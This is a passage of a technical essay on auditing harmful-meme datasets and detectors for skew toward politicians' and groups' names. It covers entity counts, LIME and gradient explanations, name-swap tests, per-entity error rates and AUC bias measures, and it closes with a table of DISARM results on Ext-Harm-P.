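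To find out whether trained models use these associations, Gardner and colleagues examined datasets of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a trained model each word on its own. In SNLI, a large dataset, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. In RTE, which is about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are unnatural input. Meme datasets are closer to RTE in size, but the effect of "Biden" may not be as small, because its skew is far stronger than the slight skew of many SNLI words, which were common ones such as "for" and "to".

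### Which associations are faults

An audit of memes needs to distinguish a politician's name from a racial slur, even when both predict the label. Gardner and colleagues regard every association between a single feature and a label as spurious, which is too broad for this purpose because it treats the two alike. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews in which people tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. Both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. The association with "pizza" depends on who wrote the reviews and could disappear or reverse with other reviewers, whereas the association with "delicious" would fail only if the word changed its meaning.

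Eisenstein concludes that an association between a feature and a label is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of fault. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether changing the feature should change the label. For most politicians in a harmful-meme dataset, it should not. Terrorist groups are an exception, because some definitions of harm exempt attacks on them.

Slurs are another exception. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A slur contributes to the harm in many memes, though others may quote it to condemn it. If memes containing a slur were rebalanced so that only an average share were harmful, the dataset would lose useful evidence, which is not the case when rebalancing memes that contain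 a politician's name.

A low z-score doesn't rule out a problem either. Eisenstein shows that a word can be evenly spread across the labels while the label still depends on it, for example when reviewers write "delicious" and "not delicious" in the right proportions. Similarly, memes showing politician A may be harmful about as often as the average meme, but mostly harmful when politician B also appears. Counting frequent combinations of entities can reveal this, although the counts quickly become small.

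### Where the Ext-Harm-P counts mislead

The Green Party has 189 harmless pairs, more than Trump, which is unlikely to reflect how often memes about US politics mention it. The likely cause is the sampling rule. A meme about the Democratic or Republican Party often contains the word "party", so "Green Party" resembles the meme's text and becomes one of its two harmless entities, whether or not the meme mentions the Greens. The same rule probably explains the Communist Party's 114 harmless pairs. Eight of the 15 entries in the harmless lists are phrases, such as "biden camp", "trump supporters" and "democrat officials", that share a word or stem with a heavily attacked politician or party.

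The rule probably also increased the skew for the attacked politicians. When a meme attacks Biden, he cannot be one of its harmless entities, so a similar name such as "biden camp" takes his place. In the training data, Biden can be labelled harmless only in memes that attack someone else. The 88% figure therefore describes the pairs a detector learns from, not the share of Harm-P's memes about Biden that are harmful. The hand-labelled test pairs would give a better idea of how memes treat Biden, but the published counts do not separate the splits.

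The lists give very little information about communities. The harmful counts are 11 for Mexicans, 7 each for "black" and "muslim", 6 for "islam" and 5 for "russian". None of these appears in the harmless list, whose fifth entry has 44 pairs. Mexicans could therefore have anywhere from 0 harmless pairs (a z-score of 4.4) to 44 (a z-score of −2.5), so the name could be associated with either harm or its absence. The harmful share for "black" and "african american" combined must be between 7% and 20%, which does rule out a strong association with harm.

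Sharma and colleagues nevertheless describe the harmful and harmless communities as mutually exclusive and treat this as a sign of inherent bias. However, a chart in the same paper plots both harmful and harmless references to the five most attacked communities, and they report that the harmful part is relatively smaller for these than for the leading politicians and organisations. These communities must therefore have harmless references too. The two lists don't overlap because each includes only five names.

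### Training an entity-only baseline

An entity-only baseline estimates how much a detector could gain from all the names together, which tests of single entities do not show. The auditor represents each meme as a row of ones and zeros marking which entities it contains, then trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the training split without the captions or images. The auditor compares its score on the test split with the full detector's score and with the score from always choosing the more common label. If the entity-only baseline comes close to the full detector, the benchmark gives little evidence that the detector has learned anything beyond names.

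The published counts for Ext-Harm-P allow a rough audit using a rule that labels a pair harmful if its entity is Biden, Trump, Obama, the Democratic Party or the Republican Party, and harmless otherwise. The rule correctly labels all 1,074 harmful pairs about these five entities. It wrongly flags their harmless pairs, which number between 247 and 351 because some counts for the parties are missing. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy is between 80% and 83% and its macro-F1 is between 78% and 80%, compared with 64% and 39% for always answering "harmless".

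This estimate overstates how well the rule performs because it uses the same counts to choose the five names and to score them. The artificial harmless pairs also inflate it, since a rule that checks for only five names correctly classifies every, or nearly every, pair about the Green Party. A proper baseline must learn its names from the training pairs and be scored on the test pairs, which are 52% harmful.

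One of Sharma and colleagues' own experiments comes close to that. They tested a reduced version of their detector, DISARM, that received the entity and the opening of a web page found by searching for the meme's text, but not the image or the caption itself. Its macro-F1 on the test pairs was 74%, compared with 78% for the full detector. The web page may have carried over part of the caption's meaning, so the 74% may not be due to names alone. But on entities that the training data never showed as harmed, the reduced version found only 7% of the harmful pairs, compared with 71% on the main test set, as one would expect if it relied heavily on the name.

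The baseline scores too low if the extractor misses many entities, and the auditor may then wrongly conclude that names are harmless as cues. It also learns nothing about entities that appear only in the test split, so it falls back on the overall rate for them. A high score can partly reflect legitimate evidence, such as the name of a terrorist group. Removing one entity at a time and retraining shows which names the score depends on. The absence of any entity may also be a cue, as in HarMeme's jokes about working from home.

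### Word lists as a weaker audit

Many papers on meme datasets list typical words instead of entity counts. For HarMeme, Pramanick and colleagues ranked words by tf-idf, a score that rises with a word's frequency under a label and falls with the number of texts that contain it. "Trump" scores 0.064 for partially harmful memes and 0.040 for very harmful ones, and is not among the top five words for harmless memes. Such a list takes minutes to produce and is enough to raise suspicion of skew. Pramanick and colleagues warn that words like "president", "trump", "obama" and "china" often introduce bias into models.

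A list of the top five words doesn't show how strong the skew is, because it gives no counts and omits every lower-ranked word. It also splits one entity across several words ("donald", "trump" and perhaps "president") and leaves out faces. The list is unreliable for small classes. Only ten of the memes behind HarMeme's lists attack an organisation, and the top words for that group, "deadline", "associated", "extra" and "ensure", may all come from one or two memes.

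Pramanick and colleagues also looked at the pictures and reported, without giving a number, that HarMeme contains many images of Trump, most of them in very harmful memes. The word list suggests that Trump is more strongly associated with partially harmful memes, and only 213 of the 3,544 memes are very harmful. Both observations may be correct, since one concerns faces and the other text, but a table of counts would have shown whether they are.

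Smirnova and Makhortykh found a related limit when they listed the most common words in automatically generated captions for their images. The lists for Putin and Zelensky shared many words, including "military", "uniform" and "diplomatic", although the memes portrayed the two men very differently. The captions described only what was literally visible, so one of the researchers had to go through groups of similar images by hand.

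### Audits published since 2025

Recent work on meme datasets tends to count who is attacked but not how often the same entities appear in harmless memes. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports that 1,078 training memes in the Hateful Memes dataset attack a religion, 1,008 attack a race and 746 attack a sex. Li and colleagues examined 3,548 harmful memes from the same source and found that 41% attacked people for their ethnicity, nationality or similar background and 31% for their religion or caste. These figures show which groups dominate the hateful class, but not whether the word "Muslim" predicts the label, because that also depends on how many harmless memes are about Muslims.

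To address the imbalance, Li and colleagues added harmful memes about women, LGBTQ people and COVID-19 from other datasets. Whether this reduced the skew depends on how many harmless memes about the same targets they also added. Their dataset, Meme3W, gives a carefully checked target for each of its 4,418 harmful memes but leaves the entity field empty for the 6,244 harmless ones, so an auditor can't use the labels to count the harmless memes about each target.

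Other papers describe the problem without measuring it. *Labels or Input?* (Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee, 2025) warns that training on Hateful Memes can lead a model to associate labels with words such as "Muslim" or "Black", and lists culturally skewed representation as a known artifact of the dataset. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) notes that Harm-P mainly targets political figures such as Trump and Obama. In Ext-Harm-P, which extends Harm-P, Biden has more harmful pairs than either of them, and an audit of only Trump and Obama would miss the strongest association in the published counts.

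*FBHM* (2026), a benchmark for hateful-meme detection, avoids much of the difficulty because its memes are made for the benchmark. Each base meme has ten versions that differ only in the community they refer to, so each community appears equally often. Overall, 67% of the memes are hateful, and if the label stays the same across the ten versions, the share is also 67% for every community. An auditor can check this directly from the list of communities and labels. For collected memes such as those in Meme3W, someone has to fill in the missing column by extracting the entities from the harmless memes and applying the same merging rules as for the harmful ones.

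## Testing whether a detector reacts to the name

An audit shows which names predict the labels in a dataset, but a detector trained on that dataset may not use them. To examine the detector itself, an auditor can use explanation methods, which estimate how much each word and image region contributed to a prediction, or name-swap tests, which replace the entity, keep the rest of the meme fixed and measure how much the score changes. Explanation methods need no edited memes, so they are an easy way to find suspicious predictions. But only a swap shows whether the same meme about someone else would have received a different score.

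### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time and needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It first divides the meme into parts that a person can recognise. In the text these are the words, and in the image they are super-pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. LIME then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed or patches greyed out, and runs the detector on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the scores:

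score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is its estimated contribution. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Their importance is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the importance falls. LIME also limits the number of parts in the formula to keep it readable. If the "harmful" score averages 0.7 with a face visible and 0.4 with it greyed out, and the other parts vary independently, the face's weight is about 0.3.

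In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in old internet discussion groups with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. Even without the message headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often. It took a second dataset to confirm the problem LIME had correctly identified: on websites about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many of the misleading words raised accuracy on the websites to 69.0%, although accuracy on the original test set fell to 88.6%.

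### The HarMeme detector and Trump's face

Pramanick and colleagues used LIME to explain how the best detector in their 2021 experiments, a version of the vision-language model VisualBERT, classified two of HarMeme's test memes. The detector classified 74% of the test memes correctly as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, compared with 65% for always answering "harmless". Annotators had labelled the first of the two memes very harmful, and the detector did too, with a probability of 65%. LIME marked Donald Trump's face and the words "corona" and "mask" as important contributors. Annotators had labelled the second meme harmless, but the detector classified it as very harmful, and LIME again marked Trump's face. Pramanick and colleagues concluded that his image had biased the detector, which did not account for the meme's meaning.

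The second meme is better evidence because the detector's answer was wrong. When a meme attacks the person shown, that person's face can properly contribute to a correct answer. Even so, LIME's result doesn't show that the detector reacted to Trump in particular. Greying out his face removes his identity, but also his expression and the presence of any person. The detector might have reacted the same way to another politician's face, and swapping one in would have tested this.

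LIME's formula also describes the detector only near one meme. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter locally without mattering overall, and that a linear formula may fit badly even near that example if the model is strongly non-linear there. Two hand-picked memes also aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would require the share of harmless memes that the detector flagged, measured separately for memes with and without Trump.

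Pramanick and colleagues explain the mistake by observing that most memes with Trump's image are very harmful. There are only 213 very harmful memes, so even if his image appeared in all of them, it could appear in at most 425 memes in total for this to be true. This is possible but unlikely. If the tf-idf scores for "trump" reflect how often the word occurs in each class, the partially harmful memes contain roughly eight times as many mentions of him as the very harmful ones.

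Faces may follow a different pattern from names, but the statement is easier to believe if "very harmful" means both degrees of harm, which together cover 1,249 memes. The skew could then explain why the detector treated Trump as a sign of harm, but not why it chose the most severe label, which applied to only 6% of the training memes.

### False alarms over group names

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, found similar mistakes in a VisualBERT detector trained on the Hateful Memes dataset. The detector flagged a harmless meme about goat meat being popular in Islamic countries. The researchers measured each word's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the score changes as the input goes gradually from a blank to the actual meme, and concluded that the detector was biased against the word "Islamic". The model's attention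 weights showed little connection between the word and any image region, so they suggest this bias comes from the text alone.

The other example paired a picture of a woman with a joke about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker. "Dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the "hateful" answer, and the detector connected them with the woman. This is a less clear case of a shortcut, because the detector had learned a real insult against women and some annotators might also have called the joke hateful. Hee and colleagues present these two memes as examples and don't report how many of the detector's false alarms involved group names.

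Hee and colleagues also compared the influence of text and image in four detectors by adding up the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. For the basic VisualBERT detector, the total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text. But the detector receives 100 image regions and an average of about 14 words, which they acknowledge may explain the difference. Dividing the totals by these numbers gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word. The totals therefore don't establish that testing faces is enough for an audit.

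### How far to trust an explanation

Explanation methods can give contradictory results for the same name. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one gradient method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word for a model's prediction, while LIME and another gradient method ranked it as the least important for the same prediction.

Bastings and colleagues tested which explanation methods to trust by planting shortcuts in text datasets. They inserted artificial words into extra training examples and set the labels according to those words. After checking that the model had learned the rule, they counted how often each method ranked the planted words highest. For the language model BERT, the best LIME setting found a single planted word in 98–100% of cases. When the label depended on two words together, it recovered 59–88% of them.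 A method that multiplies each gradient by its input found the single word in only 29–59% of cases. An auditor could run the same check on a meme detector by planting an invented politician in some of the training memes.

These experiments measure whether a method finds a shortcut that the tester already knows about. Researchers disagree about whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that they may fail, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may work. This disagreement matters less for names than for other shortcuts, because a dataset audit already provides a list of names to test.

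In *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024) tested explanations of a meme detector by intervening in the model. Their detector receives the meme together with a weighted mixture of 18 concepts, including "racism", "holocaust" and "anti-muslim". They removed a concept by setting its weight to zero and measured its causal effect as the resulting change in the predicted probability. For each test meme, they ranked the concepts by this effect and compared the ranking with those from six explanation methods, which did not include LIME.

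They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.86 for saliency, the simplest gradient method, but between −0.003 and 0.017 for the other five methods, including Integrated Gradients, which Hee and colleagues used for their word scores. This low agreement is a reason to treat the "Islamic" example as a lead to follow up rather than a finding about the cause.

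The experiment may exaggerate the problem for ordinary detectors. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained their detector so that the label would be hard to predict from the meme's own representation without the concepts. Standard VisualBERT training doesn't do this. The annotators who chose the concepts could also see the training labels and had instructions to mark every non-offensive meme as "funny", so that concept largely repeats the label. When people judged which concepts were relevant to each offensive meme, they chose only 18% of the top five in the causal ranking, slightly fewer than for the explanation methods (19–21%).

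Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also describe a harmless meme that the detector classified as offensive, and they attribute the error to the name "Mohammed" alone. But their intervention removed concepts such as "anti-muslim" and left the name in place. To test whether the name caused the error, they would have had to replace it and run the detector again.

### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) developed such a test for text in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. A toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, although all four sentences express the same hostility.

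The method starts with a set of sentences, X, that each refer to a person, and a set of names, N. In each sentence x, the tester replaces the reference with a name n to produce the sentence xₙ. The classifier's scores for the two versions are f(x) and f(xₙ). Three measures summarise the changes in score:

ScoreSens(n) = average over x of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

ScoreDev = average over x of [standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names]

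ScoreRange = average over x of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

ScoreSens shows whether a particular name raises or lowers scores on average. It can be zero even if the name has large effects, because increases in some sentences can cancel decreases in others. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much the choice of name changes scores in either direction. For the four singers above, the standard deviation is 0.08 and the range is 0.21. Adding names can widen the range but never narrow it, so a tester can compare the ranges of different detectors only by using the same list of names for each.

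A change in score has no practical effect unless it crosses the threshold for the toxic label. The fourth measure therefore compares labels. Let A be the set of sentences that the classifier calls toxic in their original form, and Aₙ the set that it calls toxic with the name n:

LabelDist = average over n of [1 − |A ∩ Aₙ| / |A ∪ Aₙ|]

The fraction is the number of sentences in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the classifier calls 100 sentences toxic in their original form and 95 toxic with the name, and 85 sentences are toxic in both versions. Then 110 sentences are toxic in at least one version, and 25 of them change label, so the distance is 25/110, or about 0.23.

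Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier, which scores text from 0 to 1, and a sentiment classifier, which scores it from −1 to 1. They took 1,000 English comments from each of four sources, each with at most 50 words and containing "he", "she" or a related pronoun, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. Starting with pronouns avoided sampling comments written about particular celebrities. They identified the controversial figures by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages.

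| Source of comments | Toxicity ScoreDev | Toxicity ScoreRange | Sentiment ScoreRange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians' posts | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.360 |
| Facebook, public figures' posts | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.376 |
| Fitocracy, a fitness site | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.364 |

A toxicity range of 0.10 to 0.12 is modest, and the average effect of a single name on Reddit was even smaller, from a decrease of almost 0.02 to an increase of just over 0.03. But small changes can flip the label of a comment near the threshold. LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this as roughly 10–40% of toxic labels being open to flipping, though the percentage is strictly of comments that the classifier labels toxic in at least one version. LabelDist also compares names with pronouns, so part of it may come from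 having any famous name in the sentence.

Names changed the score more in comments that were less toxic to begin with (correlation −0.48). If meme detectors behave similarly, a test limited to blatant attacks would miss much of the effect.

### Newer tests, with and without images

The 2019 figures describe two text classifiers of that period and can't replace a measurement on a current meme detector. The closest newer test using politicians' names also covers only text. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and asked seven large language models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. They did this in six languages and collected nearly 25 million answers.

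They measure inconsistency as the entropy of the answers to each sentence, averaged over the sentences. The entropy is zero if every politician receives the same answer, and 0.47 bits if 90% receive "neutral" and 10% "negative". All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to favour left and centrist politicians over those on the right and far right, and larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family. A newer or bigger model is therefore not necessarily less sensitive to names.

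Elbouanani and colleagues also replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The answers became more consistent, but some variation remained. That variation can't come from a politician's reputation, so a tester should subtract a similar baseline from the variation measured with real names before attributing the rest to those names.

Other text studies replace mentions of people or groups by category. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) automatically detects people's names and replaces them with common names of the same gender from a chosen country. This reveals nationality bias, but substituting ordinary French or Indian names can't show whether a detector has learned something about a particular politician.

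*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to change the face in an image while keeping the clothes, pose, background and lighting the same. The researchers used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, covering five races and two genders. In a quality check, 97.9% of the edited faces showed the intended race and gender.

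Chen and colleagues then asked five vision-language models to compare pairs of versions. The models more often chose men when asked who earned more, and women when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. The direction of the bias depended on the question, so a test of a generalist meme detector should use the exact question the operator will use.

*FBHM* applies the same principle with ten versions of each base meme, one per community. Vision-language models fine-tuned on the Hateful Memes dataset or on a dataset of misogynistic memes fell to nearly random performance on it. The models generalised poorly, but not necessarily because they reacted to the community, since the benchmark also contains 25 rhetorical devices that may have been unfamiliar to them. The share of base memes whose ten versions do not all receive the same answer would measure that reaction more directly.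 None of these studies measures how a harmful-meme detector's score changes when one politician replaces another.

### Swapping the name and the face in a meme

A tester can combine these methods into a name-swap test for memes. The tester chooses entities from the dataset audit, starting with the most skewed and including some with little skew for comparison. Each entity needs several replacements of the same kind, such as other politicians who have held a similar office.

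To swap the name in the text, the tester erases the old name from the image and prints the new one in the same font, size and position. The tester must also replace first names, nicknames, pronouns and titles that still refer to the old entity. If the detector also receives OCR text, the same changes must be made there. For a detector like MOMENTA, the tester must also regenerate the descriptive tags from the edited image.

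To swap the face, the tester uses a photograph of the replacement with a similar pose and expression, or an image editor. Masking the face is easier but gives a weaker result because, like LIME's grey patches, it removes one person without putting another in their place. If masking is the only option, the tester should mask a comparable politician's face in the same way and compare how much the detector's output changes in each case. Party logos and other identifying symbols in the image may need replacing too.

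Finally, the tester swaps the name and the face together. The following invented scores are for a harmless joke about politician A, from a detector with a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Name in text | Face | Score | Change | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | 0.82 | | Harmful |
| Editing control | A, printed again | A, another photo | 0.80 | −0.02 | Harmful |
| Name swap | B | A | 0.74 | −0.08 | Harmful |
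| Face swap | A | B | 0.51 | −0.31 | Harmful |
| Joint swap | B | B | 0.28 | −0.54 | Harmless |

The control shows that editing alone has little effect. After either single swap, the remaining cue still identifies A and the label stays the same, so a tester who tried only single swaps might wrongly conclude that the detector was sound. The joint swap lowers the score by 0.54, more than the sum of the two single-swap reductions (0.39). The single swaps help to locate the reaction, which here comes more from the face than from the name. They are less suitable for measuring its size, because a meme with one politician's name and another's face may look like a comparison between the two.

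The joint swap doesn't show whether the detector associates A with harm or B with harmlessness. Replacing A with an invented politician who has a computer-generated face can help distinguish these. If that version scored 0.55, the detector would appear to be reacting to both real politicians, in opposite directions. Swapping A into memes about B provides another check, since the scores should then rise.

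A swap test on one meme proves little, as with LIME, so the tester repeats it on a random sample of memes. The measures of Prabhakaran and colleagues then apply directly, with the original meme as x. Results for harmful and harmless memes are worth reporting separately, because a reaction to A causes false alarms among the harmless ones and may hide missed attacks on B. If the label flips in 20 of 200 memes, the flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%. Replacements in the same meme don't count as independent examples, and neither do memes made from the same template.

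A detector that gives every meme the same score would pass this test. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore look for high accuracy as well as low inconsistency. A tester can also make the opposite edit, keeping the entity and changing what the meme expresses about it. *Text or Image?* (2024) took 100 hateful memes and constructed benign counterparts with a different image or text. A sound detector's score should fall sharply after this kind of edit and stay nearly the same after a name swap. Teams can also train on swapped memes, but they then need different memes for the test.

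### When the name carries meaning

The main objection to name-swap tests is that some names change what a sentence means. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that comparing someone to Hitler is very different from comparing the same person to Gandhi, and that a good classifier should score the two differently. They reply that trends over a whole corpus still indicate systematic bias if the sentences are varied. This only partly answers the objection, because if the list of names includes Hitler, some of the average change in score will be legitimate, and adding more sentences won't remove it.

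Swapping names is much easier when the entities are comparable, such as two recent presidents of the same country rather than a dictator and a pacifist. The meme's content also has to fit the new name. A joke about falling asleep in a meeting works for almost any politician, but a meme about a criminal conviction doesn't. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded every sentence in which a new name would create a false or ungrammatical statement, such as one that called another politician "US President".

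Groups are harder to swap because many stereotypes apply to only one of them. A meme that links Muslims to goats alludes to a specific insult, which disappears if the meme is about Christians. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) built a dataset of memes whose labels depend on small details, and they note that a single word may redirect a joke to a different target. For such a meme, a large change in score after a swap may be correct.

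*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work, instructing it to replace group terms without changing the level of toxicity and to produce sentences that make sense in context. The output may not meet these requirements, so people still have to check it. For *FBHM*, four researchers reviewed about 800 candidate templates and kept the 500 that they unanimously judged suitable for the intended communities. Two experts also labelled the 500 base memes independently. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but this doesn't show that they would have agreed on all ten versions of each meme.

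The safest check is to have annotators label the original and the swapped meme without seeing them side by side, and to keep only the pairs that receive the same label. The annotators should have different political views, because their loyalties could bias which pairs are kept. If the detector then labels the two versions differently, one of its labels must disagree with the annotators, whatever the names mean in other contexts.

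This selection also narrows the test to mostly generic jokes and insults, while many real political memes depend on who did what. A detector could treat names consistently in generic memes and still misjudge the political ones, so testers also need to measure error rates on real memes about each entity, including entities absent from the training data.

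## Measuring errors target by target, including unseen targets

A tester who has real memes with reliable labels can count a detector's mistakes separately for each entity. An overall score hides the differences between entities, partly because test memes usually share the skew of the training memes, so a detector that relies on names can score well on both. The overall score is also an average in which rarely mentioned entities count for little. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless memes, 50 of them about politician A, and a detector flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its false positive rate is 60% for memes about A and 10% for the rest, but the overall rate is only 12.5%.

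### Error rates for each entity

For each entity, the tester measures the share of harmless memes mentioning it that the detector flags as harmful (the false positive rate) and the share of harmful memes mentioning it that the detector misses (the false negative rate, or 1 minus recall). The tester uses the meme's label if the detector gives one label per meme, even when the entity is only a bystander, and the pair's label if the detector judges meme–entity pairs. A meme that mentions two politicians counts towards the rates of both.

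An entity's gap in false-positive or false-negative rate is the rate on memes that mention it minus the rate on memes that don't. A detector satisfies equalised odds if both gaps are zero for every entity. It can still flag different shares of memes about different entities. If memes about politician A are harmful more often than memes about politician B, a perfect detector will flag a larger share of the memes about A, and both gaps will still be zero. Precision is less useful for this comparison because it rises with the share of an entity's memes that are harmful, even if the detector's error rates are the same for every entity.

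A gap in error rates between targets doesn't prove that the detector reacts to the name. Memes attacking B may rely more on irony, for example, which would raise the false negative rate for B even if the detector ignored the name. A name-swap test can separate the two explanations. A detector with no gap can still be unfair, because the measured error rates depend on the labels. If annotators were too quick to call memes about A harmful and the detector learned the same habit, its false alarms would count as correct answers. A detector that flags every meme also has no gaps, so the error rates matter as well as the differences between them.

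### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

Error rates change with the threshold the operator chooses. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that use the classifier's scores directly. These measures build on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, while 0.5 is no better than guessing.

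Borkan and colleagues calculate three AUCs for each group, comparing the examples that mention it with the rest, which they call the background:

- Subgroup AUC compares the group's harmful examples with its own harmless ones. A low value means that the detector can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful background examples with the group's harmless ones. A low value warns of false alarms about the group.
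- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background examples with the group's harmful ones. A low value warns of missed attacks on the group.

The name rule from the introduction shows why it helps to compute a separate AUC for each target. The dataset had 100 memes about A, 80 of them harmful, and 100 about B, 20 of them harmful. Suppose a detector gives every meme about A a score of 0.8 and every meme about B a score of 0.2. Counting ties as half, its overall AUC is 0.80, which looks respectable, but its AUC is only 0.50 within each target because all memes about the same target get the same score.

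| Measure | Politician A | Politician B |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BPSN AUC | 0 | 1 |
| BNSP AUC | 1 | 0 |

The detector does no better than chance within each politician's memes. Every harmless meme about A scores above every harmful meme about B, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful memes about B also flags all the harmless ones about A. Hate-speech researchers have since adopted the three measures, but *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports each as an average across identity terms. In this example, the average BPSN AUC would be 0.5, which hides that all the false alarms are about A. An auditor should therefore report each entity's values separately.

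AUC can miss a bias that doesn't put any harmless example above a harmful one. If memes about A score slightly too high but the classes remain separable, all three AUCs are still 1, although a badly placed threshold could produce false alarms only for A. Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap detects this shift. For harmful memes, it is

½ − P(a harmful background meme scores higher than a harmful meme about the entity)

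The tester calculates a second value in the same way from harmless memes. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and positive values mean the entity's memes tend to score higher. Even this measure can miss a problem. Borkan and colleagues show that all of their measures can stay the same when a group's scores are more spread out but have the same average.

They applied the measures to two public toxicity models, using constructed sentences and a new test set of nearly 2 million comments. Annotators had marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of these comments. Few meme datasets have nearly this many labelled mentions, so uncertainty is a much larger problem for memes.

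### How much a small group can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For an observed rate p among n examples, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a detector finds 11 of 16 harmful memes, its recall is 0.69 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.86. It may therefore miss more than half of such attacks or only one in seven. With 110 of 160, the recall is the same but the interval narrows to between 0.61 and 0.75.

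As with the z-score, shared templates and several pairs from one meme make the true uncertainty larger.

### DISARM and its three test sets

Sharma and colleagues designed their detector, DISARM, to classify whether a meme harms a given entity, including entities absent from its training data. Its inputs are the meme, the entity's name and, as background, the title and first paragraph of the top web page found by searching for the meme's caption.

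DISARM processes these inputs in stages. It looks up the entity in a table of 300-number vectors, which it learns during training, and combines the vector with CLIP's encoding of the background text. Separately, the language model BERT reads the caption together with the entity's name. DISARM joins the two results, combines them with CLIP's encoding of the image, and passes everything to a small classifier. To combine two encodings x and y, it mostly uses low-rank bilinear pooling:

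f = Pᵀ tanh(Uᵀx ∘ Vᵀy) + b

U, V, P and b are learned parameters, and ∘ multiplies matching elements. Because of this multiplication, an image's effect can depend on the text and entity that accompany it.

The researchers tested DISARM and ten other detectors on three sets of hand-labelled pairs from Ext-Harm-P:

- Seen entities, which all appeared in training: 316 harmful pairs and 296 harmless ones.
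- Entities never harmful in training: 27 harmful pairs and 94 harmless ones.
- Entities entirely absent from training: 16 harmful pairs and 76 harmless ones.

The table shows recall on the harmful pairs, followed by the false positive rate on the harmless ones. All results are averages of five runs.

| Detector | Seen | Never harmful in training | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (text only) | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.49 |
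| VGG (image only) | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.41 |
| ViLBERT | 0.82 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| ViLBERT CC | 0.77 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| DISARM | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.24 |

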